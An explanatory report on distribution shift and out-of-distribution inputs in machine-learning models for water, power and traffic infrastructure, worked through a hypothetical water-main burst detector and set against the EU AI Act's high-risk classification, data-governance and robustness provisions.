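# Representative training data and out-of-distribution inputs in AI for critical infrastructure

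## What does it mean for an input to lie outside a model's data?

Operators of water networks, power grids and road traffic increasingly use machine-learning models, which derive their rules from recorded examples, whereas older software follows rules written by an engineer. Such a model is dependable only under conditions like those in its examples. Under other conditions it still returns an answer in the same format, often with the same apparent confidence, and this becomes a safety problem once the answer moves a valve or a switch. An input unlike the examples is usually called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The term covers several situations that need different remedies.

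In a hypothetical town, a model reads the water network's flow, pressure and pump speed once a minute and estimates whether a main, one of the large pipes under the streets, is about to burst. If it issues a warning, a shut-off valve closes. The street floods if the model misses a burst, and a false warning leaves taps and perhaps fire hydrants dry. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in water-pressure monitoring as a safety component, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

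The town builds its model from old readings, each paired with a record of what happened next. The EU's AI Act distinguishes three uses of such data, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data are used to fit the model's learnable parameters, the numbers that the learning procedure adjusts. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained model and to tune settings that the procedure does not learn, such as the model's size. Testing data are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market or into service. The town might train on two years of readings, validate on the next spring and test on the autumn after that.

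A good test score is evidence of how a model will perform next year only if next year's readings come from the same distribution as the old ones. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, call this the closed-world assumption. It is hard to meet in water networks. Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges, Methods, Data*, describe demand that follows daily, weekly and seasonal cycles and also responds to weather and holidays, while sensors are few and records of leaks or extreme weather are scarce. A test can hide these problems. If the town shuffled its minute-by-minute readings and tested on a random tenth of them, nearly every test reading would closely match one in the training data. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *MGSB*, similarly write that many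 pipeline leak detectors look strong because their training and test data share operating conditions.

### How a distribution shifts

Write x for the readings and y for the truth the model should predict: burst imminent, or not. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each combination of readings occurs, p(y|x) is the chance of a burst given the readings, p(y) is the overall frequency of imminent bursts, and p(x|y) is the distribution of readings when a burst is or is not imminent. A distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use. The named kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

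Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, when the town connects a new district, morning flow rises, the pump runs faster, and combinations of readings that were rare in the training data now occur daily, though each still implies the same risk to the pipes as before. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes the equivalent for traffic signals, where the inputs are vehicle counts per lane and the traffic volume drifts away from what it was in training. In such cases, the model can be far off even though the true relationship between x and y is unchanged, because it learned that relationship only where it had data, and a good fit in one range of inputs may not extend to the next.

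A recalibrated sensor is harder to classify. Hodge and colleagues say that sensor faults can cause covariate shift, as can a software module that assumes Celsius where the system assumes Fahrenheit. But if recalibration adds 0.2 bar to every pressure reading, a reading of 3.0 bar now stands for the state that used to read 2.8. The chance of a burst given "3.0" has therefore probably changed too, and by the strict definition this is no longer pure covariate shift. The town can keep its old data and only needs to collect more when the new district opens, but after the recalibration the old data are wrong by 0.2 bar until someone corrects them.

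**Label shift** occurs when p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of an epidemic, in which more patients have pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Pipe bursts fit this pattern because a failing pipe causes the readings, not the other way round, and bursts become more common in winter. In the University at Buffalo's *What causes water main breaks?* (2026), the engineer Xudong Fan explains that freezing and thawing deform the soil and put extra stress on pipes.

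The effect on the model follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a pattern of readings is 100 times as common in the run-up to a burst as at other times. If one minute in 10,000 falls in such a run-up, the probability that a burst is imminent when the pattern appears is about 1%. If a cold spell raises that to five minutes in 10,000, the probability is about 4.8%. A model trained in mild weather still outputs 1%, so it warns too seldom.

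The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as Lipton and colleagues do, but the transportation paper's definition holds p(y|x) fixed, which would make label shift a by-product of covariate shift.

**Concept drift**, or concept shift, is a change in p(y|x) itself, so that the same readings come to mean something else. If the town replaces its cast-iron mains with PVC, a pressure surge that was a bad sign in the old pipes may be harmless in the new ones. Landers (2024), reporting on a Utah State University survey of 802 water utilities in the United States and Canada, gives 28.6 breaks a year per 100 miles of cast-iron pipe and 2.9 for PVC. Those rates don't establish how harmless the surge would be, and some of the tenfold gap is presumably due to age, since manufacturers no longer make cast-iron mains and the surviving ones are old. Concept drift also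 overlaps with label shift, which alters p(y|x) as well, as the winter arithmetic shows. If the new pipes merely burst less often, label shift would describe the change completely. The wider term, concept drift, is needed if the readings leading up to a failure also look different in plastic than in brittle iron.

Researchers who study water networks often use "concept drift" even more loosely. Vaquet and colleagues apply it to any change in the distribution over time, including changes caused by seasons and leaks.

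**Semantic shift**, in the sense that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give it, means that inputs arrive from a class the model has no label for, so that no answer it can give is right. A plain yes-or-no warning is immune to this, because a burst is either imminent or not. But suppose the town extends the model to name the cause of a pressure drop, with "burst" and "hydrant in use" as the only labels. A failing pressure sensor then produces an input with no correct label. (Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" more broadly, as a heading for label shift and concept shift together.)

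Real changes seldom fit only one of these categories. The new district causes covariate shift in the morning, but it may also cause concept drift, because a 3 a.m. flow that once indicated a leak may now be the ordinary use of a few hundred households. The distinction matters because the inputs alone reveal only some of these changes. Higher morning flow is visible in the readings. But if new pipes leave p(x) unchanged, readings taken after the work look like those taken before it, and the town learns of the change only from outcomes, such as warnings when no pipe has burst.

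### Three regions of input space

Shift is a property of a set of readings. A single reading can lie outside three different things, and people often use "unfamiliar" loosely because they treat the three as one.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. The town's might specify all seasons, pump speeds up to the rated maximum, and the pipe network as mapped on a given date. The training distribution is the pattern of inputs, and of their frequencies, from which the training data came. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

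D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the true one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, relax this to inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. Two models that share a training set will generally differ in scope. An operator can check a reading against the written ODD and can estimate how well it fits the training distribution, but cannot check it against the model scope at the moment of use, since that takes the true answer.

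"Out-of-distribution" has no settled definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) treats an input as in scope if the model's internal representation contains the features that its output has been shown to depend on. This is easier to monitor than correctness, but the output can still be wrong when those features are present.

Training data does not always fill the operational design domain (ODD), and a model is not always right where it has data. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD, in line with good practice, but only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in their aircraft-landing data satisfied the ODD they had adopted.

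An input can be inside the ODD but absent from the data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the detector's ODD, unlike a Chinese sign, but the model may never learn it if only a few training images contain it. In the town, the ODD includes hard frost, but the training years may have had none. The data can also lack a combination of familiar conditions. For example, the record may include full pump speed and very low flow, but never both at once, as happens when someone has left a valve shut. Suleiman and colleagues describe a harsher case from pipelines that carry both liquid and gas. Leak detectors trained on flow with small bubbles do poorly once large gas pockets form, because the pockets cause pressure surges about ten times the size of the leak signal.

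A model can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Guérin and colleagues tested an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test photographs, then brightened the photographs step by step. Accuracy was still 80.4% after the first step, and further steps lowered it to 55.2% and then 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every photograph brightened by one step would have rejected about four correct answers for each wrong one it caught. In the town, the new district's morning peak is probably such an input. It is higher than any peak in the data, but flow, pressure and pump speed keep their usual relation.

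The same series shows that there is no natural threshold for calling an input "unfamiliar", and the one chosen can be odd. Suleiman and colleagues class a stretch of readings as outside the training region if it is farther from the centre of the training data than the median distance of those data, which makes half of the training data out-of-distribution.

Operators ought to worry most about familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which always distinguishes strange images from familiar ones. Even where all the strange images belonged to new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most trials. Some of the town's errors will also be on familiar inputs, and a better model would not remove them all. If a corroded main gives way after an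 ordinary evening, three readings a minute may not contain the information needed to predict it. Attackers can also cause such errors on purpose, by altering an input too slightly for a person to notice.

### Bursts and unfamiliar inputs

An OOD input differs from what plant engineers call an anomaly. An OOD input is a departure from the training distribution, while an anomaly, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) stresses, is a departure from a normal state that somebody has defined in advance. In a water network, an anomaly may be a leak, a burst, a sensor fault or an open hydrant. If the town's training data contain two hundred bursts with the readings before each, the next burst of that kind is an anomaly in the network but an ordinary input to the model. A monitor that rejected it as OOD would suppress the warning the model is meant to give,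 just when the valve should close. Li and colleagues similarly note that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, without any distribution shift.

An input can also be out-of-distribution without being anomalous. On the new district's first morning, the readings may match nothing in the data even though every pipe is sound. An input can also be both, as when a main bursts during a frost that the data doesn't cover.

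How closely out-of-distribution inputs coincide with faults depends on the training data. Industrial equipment rarely fails, so its records consist almost entirely of healthy operation. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) notes that most industrial fault detectors therefore learn only healthy behaviour and treat deviations from it as suspect. A burst is out-of-distribution for such a detector by design, and so is data from a new district. The same paper notes that loads, weather and control strategies also shift the data substantially when no fault is present.

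In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell failures from normal changes in operation, using simulated data from a steel-rolling mill. A new product there can change the sensor readings in much the same way as a failing bearing. Mistaking the product for a failure stops production unnecessarily. The opposite mistake is worse, because software that updates itself to follow new conditions may adapt to the failure and treat it as normal. Their method shows a human expert how each sensor's influence on the model's output has changed, and the expert decides whether there is a failure.

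A model that monitors a water network can learn to treat a leak as normal. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) treats a leak as drift, compares recent readings with a reference window, and after an alarm retrains its model on data from around or after the alarm. If nobody has repaired the leak by then, the new baseline includes it.

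*TARD* (2025), a fault-detection method for changing operating conditions, separates control variables, which set the conditions, from sensor measurements, which show how the equipment responds. A change in the control variables then suggests a new operating condition, to which the model should adapt, and not necessarily a fault. In the town, pump speed would be the control variable, and flow and pressure would be the measurements. This works well enough if a person sets the pump speed. But if an automatic controller sets it to keep the pressure steady, a main that starts to give way changes the control variable too, because the controller speeds up the pump when the pressure drops.

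## Which infrastructure systems does the EU AI Act bind, and from when?

The AI Act's requirements on training data, robustness and human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. Whether the town's burst model is high-risk depends on what it is for, what happens when it fails, and possibly who runs the waterworks. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act through Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists uses, and its point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws on things like lifts, gas appliances and radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must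 undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The Act covers aviation and rail through Section B of Annex I, not Annex III, point 2. Its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to Section B sectors. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore find any data requirements in aviation law. The same regulation moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

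### The Commission's draft test

Most operators of grids, water networks and roads will need to look at Annex III, where classification depends largely on the term "safety component". The European Commission published its reading of the term on 19 May 2026 in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). To be high-risk under point 2 of the annex, a system must be intended as a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has identified as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services.

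The draft recognises a safety component in critical infrastructure "only if" it performs one of six functions:

- detecting situations that may lead directly to injury or property damage, such as abnormal behaviour in a network;
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection that would put the infrastructure and people directly at risk if nobody met it;
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal;
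- controlling or limiting possible harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs;
- mitigating the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

The last of these could matter for detectors that monitor other models. For example, a runtime monitor for the burst model might itself be a safety component, if it is an AI system.

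Under the European Commission's test, the system itself must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission excludes systems that are merely "supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" and those used solely for cybersecurity.

The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are still a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and no adopted text appears to have followed by early December. A software vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), gives the end of the year as the expected date. The guidelines would not be binding even after adoption, according to the part on general principles, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026),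 which leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU.

### Which side of the line?

The draft's examples are more informative than its definitions. All those in the table assume that the operator is a critical entity.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasting where separate systems handle safety; warnings of impending outages sent to a control centre |
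| Water | AI pressure sensor; prediction of sewer overflow that affects drinking water | No example |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights accordingly; recognising heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic-flow analysis that does not itself trigger changes; predictive maintenance |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines with independent safety systems |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
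| Digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Prediction of network load |

Both traffic systems analyse live traffic data, but one changes the signals, so its errors affect the junction without anyone acting on them. The other gives information to planners and controllers. Demand forecasting is also excluded, but because other systems keep the grid safe if the forecast is wrong.

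In the town, the model's output closes a valve, so the model resembles the traffic lights example. The model detects a situation that can lead directly to flooding, and closing the valve is a kind of safe stop. It also closely resembles the pressure sensor in the table.

The town could not easily avoid the high-risk class by redesigning the system. The European Commission holds that human involvement, such as a controller confirming each closure, has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. If the town split the system into one AI component that scores the readings and another that decides whether to close the valve, the draft would treat the two as a single system. A genuine backup is more likely to help. If a mechanical valve shut by itself whenever the flow passed a fixed limit, the assessment would have to take that into account, though the draft doesn't specify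 how much weight to give it.

Article 6(3) also exempts systems within a listed use if they pose no significant risk and only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions, or prepare an assessment. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use to infrastructure operators, since a system that directly protects a network does more than any of those things.

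The town's model could fall outside point 2 because of its water supplier's status. McCann FitzGerald point out that point 2 does not cover the same system when an organisation without the critical-entity designation uses it. A small town's supplier may well lack that designation, in which case the model could close the same valve without being high-risk under Annex III.

Point 2 does not mention designation. The European Commission derives this condition from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and a court could interpret that reference differently. A reasonable argument for the Commission's reading is that Recital 55 of the Act refers to failures that endanger life and health "at large scale", and a small supplier's failures are usually local. However, a local failure can be just as dangerous to the people it affects.

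The condition also creates a problem for providers, the companies that develop AI systems or place them on the market. The Act requires a provider to classify its system before sale, but a customer may want to keep its designation as a critical entity confidential. The Commission says that a critical entity can demand a compliant system in its purchase contract without giving the reason.

### Can advice be a safety component?

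The draft is deliberately narrow. Nearly every tool in a control room can contribute to an accident through some chain of events. If any such chain were enough to make a tool high-risk, load-forecasting and maintenance-planning tools would all qualify. Operators would then bear the full cost of compliance even for tools that add a warning to existing safeguards, and some would presumably go without the warning. The legislators had a similar concern, and in the recitals of the European Union's July regulation they describe the Act's original definition of a safety component as unclear enough to extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

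A model that only advises can still lead to a dangerous decision. The European Commission puts outage warnings outside the class partly because a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage, since the system "does not act on itself" and only gives the control centre more options. This reasoning addresses false alarms but not missed outages. Controllers who have come to rely on the warnings may assume the grid is fine when none appears, and fail to switch the loads that would have prevented the outage. False alarms can also cause harm. In the town, a controller who trusts a mistaken warning may close the valve and leave the hydrants dry.

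The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and lead to faults in the electricity supply, but sees no "direct link" to harm.

The examples are also hard to reconcile with one another. Grid anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but another entry excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks, because it only enriches the decision. A provider could describe much the same software either way. Detecting the need for maintenance is one of the six safety functions, yet both predictive-maintenance examples are excluded. The road example is excluded partly because the road system can function without it. The bridge can also run without its system, but the Commission compares that system to an emergency button and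 counts it as high-risk.

Since the Commission published the draft, the July regulation has added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which bear on advisory systems. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety", which are safety components regardless. The regulation also keeps both alternatives in the definition of a safety component, so a system can still qualify because its failure would be dangerous, whatever its intended purpose.

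The Commission's draft does apply the failure test to Annex I products. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is meant to save fuel, but it counts as a safety component because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The draft's infrastructure chapter leaves little room for the same reasoning because its list of six functions is closed.

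This makes the objection considerably stronger. Demand forecasting should stay outside the class under either test, provided the separate safety systems work without it. If the test is what a system's failure would endanger, the imbalance forecaster is harder to exclude, and so is an advisory burst model whose controllers have no other timely sign of a burst. The final guidelines may settle such cases. Until then, a provider takes a risk by relying on an out-of-scope example if a failure of its own system could plausibly hurt someone.

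### When the duties begin

No infrastructure operator has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The July regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to **2 December 2027** for Annex III and **2 August 2028** for Annex I. The legislators said the main reasons were late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

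Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to operators of systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers all units of the same type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a burst detector in November 2027, it can keep selling copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

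This rule is awkward for models that learn from data. Suppose the town puts its model into service in the autumn of 2027 and connects the new district two years later. The old training data would no longer match the network, so the sensible response would be to retrain or redesign the model. But a redesign could end the exemption, which the town would keep if it left the outdated model alone. Article 111(2) doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining the same design on new readings would count as a significant change.

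The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) must bring these systems into compliance by **2 August 2030**, even if the design has not changed. If the town's water supplier is a critical entity and also a department of the town hall, that deadline would apply to its 2027 model. A private supplier with the same designation could keep an unchanged model in service beyond 2030. Many water suppliers are companies owned by a municipality, and whether the deadline applies to them would depend on whether the company itself counts as a public authority.

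## What does Article 10 require of the data, and what do other articles add?

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to develop high-risk systems on training, validation and testing data that meet the criteria in its paragraphs 2, 3 and 4. The European Union's July regulation left those paragraphs unchanged. It adjusted the wording of paragraphs 1 and 6 and moved the contents of paragraph 5, which let providers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, to a new Article 4a. The move hardly affects the burst model, since readings of flow, pressure and pump speed contain no such data.

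The European Commission's *Article 10* page has the amended text under a summary that is stricter than the law. According to the summary, data sets must be representative and free of errors. The binding text only requires them to be "sufficiently" representative, and to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". Much of the disagreement about Article 10 is about qualifiers like these.

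Suppose the town's water supplier is a critical entity, which makes the burst model high-risk. Suppose also that the supplier builds the model for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer.

### What the provider has to write down

Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices appropriate for the system's intended purpose. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes compliance advice for engineers, points out that the article doesn't fully define "data governance" or "data management". The article does list the subjects these practices must cover, and most of them are fairly concrete for the town.

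The provider must formulate its assumptions, particularly about what the data should measure and represent. The town's supplier assumes, for example, that the time in a repair record is when the main burst. If a main failed at four in the morning and residents first phoned at seven, 180 readings taken after the burst would be wrongly labelled "burst imminent". The supplier also assumes that a reading of 3.0 bar means the same pressure throughout the record, which would be false if the gauge had been recalibrated. Errors in the labels count as much as errors in the readings, because the recital that explains Article 10 expressly includes labels in the data that should be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page).

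The provider must also assess whether the data are available, plentiful and suitable. One reading a minute for two years gives just over a million readings. But if one minute in 10,000 falls in the run-up to a burst, only about 105 of those readings are examples of what the model has to recognise. If each run-up lasts half an hour, those examples come from only three or four bursts.

The provider must also identify relevant data gaps or shortcomings "that prevent compliance with this Regulation", and how it can address them. The missing hard frost is an obvious candidate. However, the wording is circular. A gap counts only if it prevents compliance, compliance depends on whether the data are sufficiently representative, and the Act doesn't define how representative is sufficient. A cautious supplier would list the frost anyway, because the record would help whoever has to decide in January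 whether to trust the model.

Finally, providers must examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, when the burst model warns, the valve closes, the pressure on the main falls, and the main may never burst. The record then shows a suspicious pattern of readings with no burst after it. If the supplier retrains on that record, the model learns to treat the pattern as harmless and becomes less likely to warn with each burst it prevents.

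### Representative of what?

Paragraph 3 sets the central requirement: data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and error-free as possible, and they must have "the appropriate statistical properties". The Act doesn't list those properties, set a threshold such as a minimum number of examples per condition, or name a reference distribution, so the provider has to decide what the data should represent.

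The town could plausibly choose data that represents ordinary minutes of operation, bursts, the pipes in the ground, or the conditions of the next ten years. A record that matches ordinary minutes contains almost no bursts, and one with many bursts may come mostly from a few old streets. Data from two mild winters can match the recent past exactly and still omit the frost that will eventually occur while the model is in use.

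Representativeness and completeness can also conflict. If the supplier adds extra bursts to its training data, the data cover more of the relevant conditions but no longer reflect how often bursts occur in ordinary operation. The Act requires both qualities without ranking them, but it qualifies them differently. Data must be complete "to the best extent possible", which depends on what the provider can achieve, so a supplier with no access to frost data could argue that its data are as complete as it can make them. The same supplier would find it harder to argue that its data are "sufficiently representative", because that depends on the purpose, and the model is intended to run all winter.

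Paragraph 3 eases the conflict somewhat by allowing providers to meet the criteria with a combination of data sets. The supplier could train on data with extra bursts and test on data in which bursts occur at their natural frequency. Read literally, the clause would also let the supplier train on summers and test on winters, since the two sets together cover the year. The model would then have no winter training data, a gap that the test would hopefully reveal.

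The criteria apply "in view of the intended purpose", which the provider defines. The Act's definition of that purpose, as Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces it, includes "the specific context and conditions of use". A supplier that specifies "not for use below freezing" for a burst detector therefore needs no data from freezing weather, but this rules out using the detector in the season when mains burst most. The supplier would also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse under Article 9, and it is easy to foresee that someone will leave the detector running on a cold night.

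Under paragraph 6, if an AI system does not learn from training data, paragraphs 2 to 4 apply only to its testing data. Suppose the town used a program that reasons from engineers' encoded knowledge of pipes and pressures. The supplier would need no training record, but it would still need representative test cases, including frost, to find out whether the engineers' knowledge holds in winter. A fixed alarm that sounds when pressure drops below 2 bar would probably fall outside the Act, because an AI system, as defined in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, "infers" how to generate its outputs.

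### Using another town's data

Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate. The Act defines none of these adjectives. For a water network, geography presumably includes hills, which change the pressure, and soil that freezes. Context could include pipe materials and the position of hydrants. Behaviour is how much water people use and when; in a holiday resort, use might double in August. Function is what the system does with its output. A model that closes a valve needs data on situations in which closing it would be dangerous, such as when a fire crew is drawing on a hydrant, while a model that only ranks pipes for inspection probably doesn't need such data.

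Suppose the supplier buys a model instead of building one, and the vendor trained it in a flat town with plastic pipes, while the buyer's town has hills and cast-iron pipes. Paragraph 4 doesn't prohibit the sale, because data need to reflect the setting only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Data from one flat town are hard to defend if the vendor sells the model for municipal water networks in general, but they may be adequate if it sells the model for flat networks with plastic pipes, because the hilly town is then outside the intended purpose. Whether the data comply therefore depends largely on how the vendor describes its product, and a buyer should read that description before the accuracy figures.

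Article 42(1) gives vendors a reason to collect local data. A system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if it has been both trained and tested on data reflecting the setting where it is intended to be used. Only testing the flat-town model on a year of the buyer's readings would not meet this condition, but it would still give the buyer the best evidence available.

### Can anyone audit this?

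Leaving numbers out of Article 10 makes sense for several reasons. The article applies to systems that mark exams, screen job applicants and monitor bridges, and a minimum number of examples that suited one of them would make no sense for another. A rule that data must follow historical frequencies would penalise the supplier for adding extra examples of bursts. Open wording also allows the requirements to become stricter without new legislation. Article 8, in the copy on Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* page, ties compliance to "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so a method of finding gaps that is unusual today may be expected in five years.

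The European Union's legislators made a similar argument about monitoring plans in July. They withdrew the Commission's power to impose a binding template for these plans, partly so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

The opposing complaint is that nobody can check compliance with a standard this open. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews with certification experts and described the draft Act's requirements as very abstract, with no specific starting point for companies. They also explained why representativeness is especially hard to certify. Developers often turn to machine learning because a problem's causes and effects are too complicated to work out by hand, and a certifier who doesn't know what drives the outcome can't easily tell which conditions the data should contain. They expected technical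 standards to supply the detail, but the standard on data is still unfinished, and the final Act is no more specific on this point than the draft.

An auditor can check whether the supplier wrote down its assumptions, counted the burst mains in its data and recorded that hard frost is missing, but can't determine from the Act whether two mild winters are enough. One competent auditor might accept the data because hard frost occurs on few days, while another might reject it because many mains burst on those days. They would be judging the data against different target distributions, and most of their disagreement would go away if the supplier had to state its target. The Act doesn't expressly require that, but the duty to formulate assumptions about what the data represent comes close, and the supplier could naturally record its target there.

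A water supplier's system may have no outside auditor. The recitals of the July regulation indicate that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve an outside assessment body, so the supplier assesses its own compliance and an authority may examine the documentation later. Under Recital 67, providers can choose to hire certified services to verify their data governance.

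The Act does require providers to set thresholds for testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. For example, the supplier might commit in advance to missing no more than one burst in twenty. This threshold applies to the system's performance, but it also indirectly constrains the data, because the test record must contain enough bursts to check it. If the record contains four bursts and the model catches them all, the supplier has shown very little, since a model that misses half of all bursts would catch four out of four about 6% of the time. An auditor can object that four bursts are too few without first settling what "sufficiently representative" means.

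### What applies when an input is unfamiliar

The Act's articles on the requirements for high-risk systems do not use the terms "out-of-distribution" or "distribution shift", but several of them apply when the first hard frost arrives or the new district opens.

Before the model goes into service, Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Frost is foreseeable, and so is a new district that the town has planned. If nobody could have foreseen a condition, the provider considers it only later, when evaluating data from the system's operation.

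Limits on valid inputs belong in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what those instructions must contain, including any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A vendor that knows its data contain no frost should therefore disclose that frost may make the model less accurate. The list also includes specifications for the input data, where one would expect to find maximum flows and pressures. But these are required only "when appropriate", and the vendor may instead provide "any other relevant information" about the data sets. A vendor might argue that a general description of its data is enough, which would leave the buyer with no numerical limits to check readings against.

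Article 15 covers robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". A broken pressure gauge is plainly a fault. The new district is harder to classify under these terms, because its pumps, pipes and sensors work properly and only the readings are new. The duty to perform consistently covers it better. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and treats distribution shift as a matter of non-adversarial robustness, meaning robustness to changes that no attacker has caused.

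The Act comes closest to describing out-of-distribution inputs in Recital 75, which AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, quotes in a guide to robustness. The recital adds "unexpected situations" to the list of errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when there are certain anomalies or when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries", which closely matches a runtime monitor with a fallback. However, a recital helps courts interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself, and Article 15 provides only that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy such as backup or fail-safe plans. Predetermined boundaries also detect only the conditions that someone thought to set limits for. On the first frosty night, for example, flow, pressure and pump speed could all stay within their usual ranges, so limits on those readings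 would not detect the change.

Human overseers are supposed to notice what the technical measures miss. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to enable them to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", to override the output and to stop the system "in a safe state". In the town, a new reading arrives every minute and the valve closes by itself. A controller who sees three ordinary-looking numbers can't realistically recognise that their combination is new, so effective oversight seems to need software that flags unfamiliar inputs. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such software. It is also not obvious whether the safe state is an open valve or a closed one.

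Article 26, as given on the European Commission's page, also requires deployers to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative", to the extent that they control the data. A model in use receives one reading at a time, and a single reading can't be representative, so the requirement makes more sense for the stream of readings as a whole. A water supplier that bought its model can keep the gauges calibrated, replace broken ones and leave the sensors where the vendor assumed they would be, but it can't control the weather or how much water people use. The duty therefore covers a gauge that reads 0.2 bar too high, but probably not a change in readings caused by frost.

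Another part of Article 26 applies to the frost. It requires deployers to follow the instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Suspending a burst detector is also risky, because the town then has no warning unless it has kept some other safeguard.

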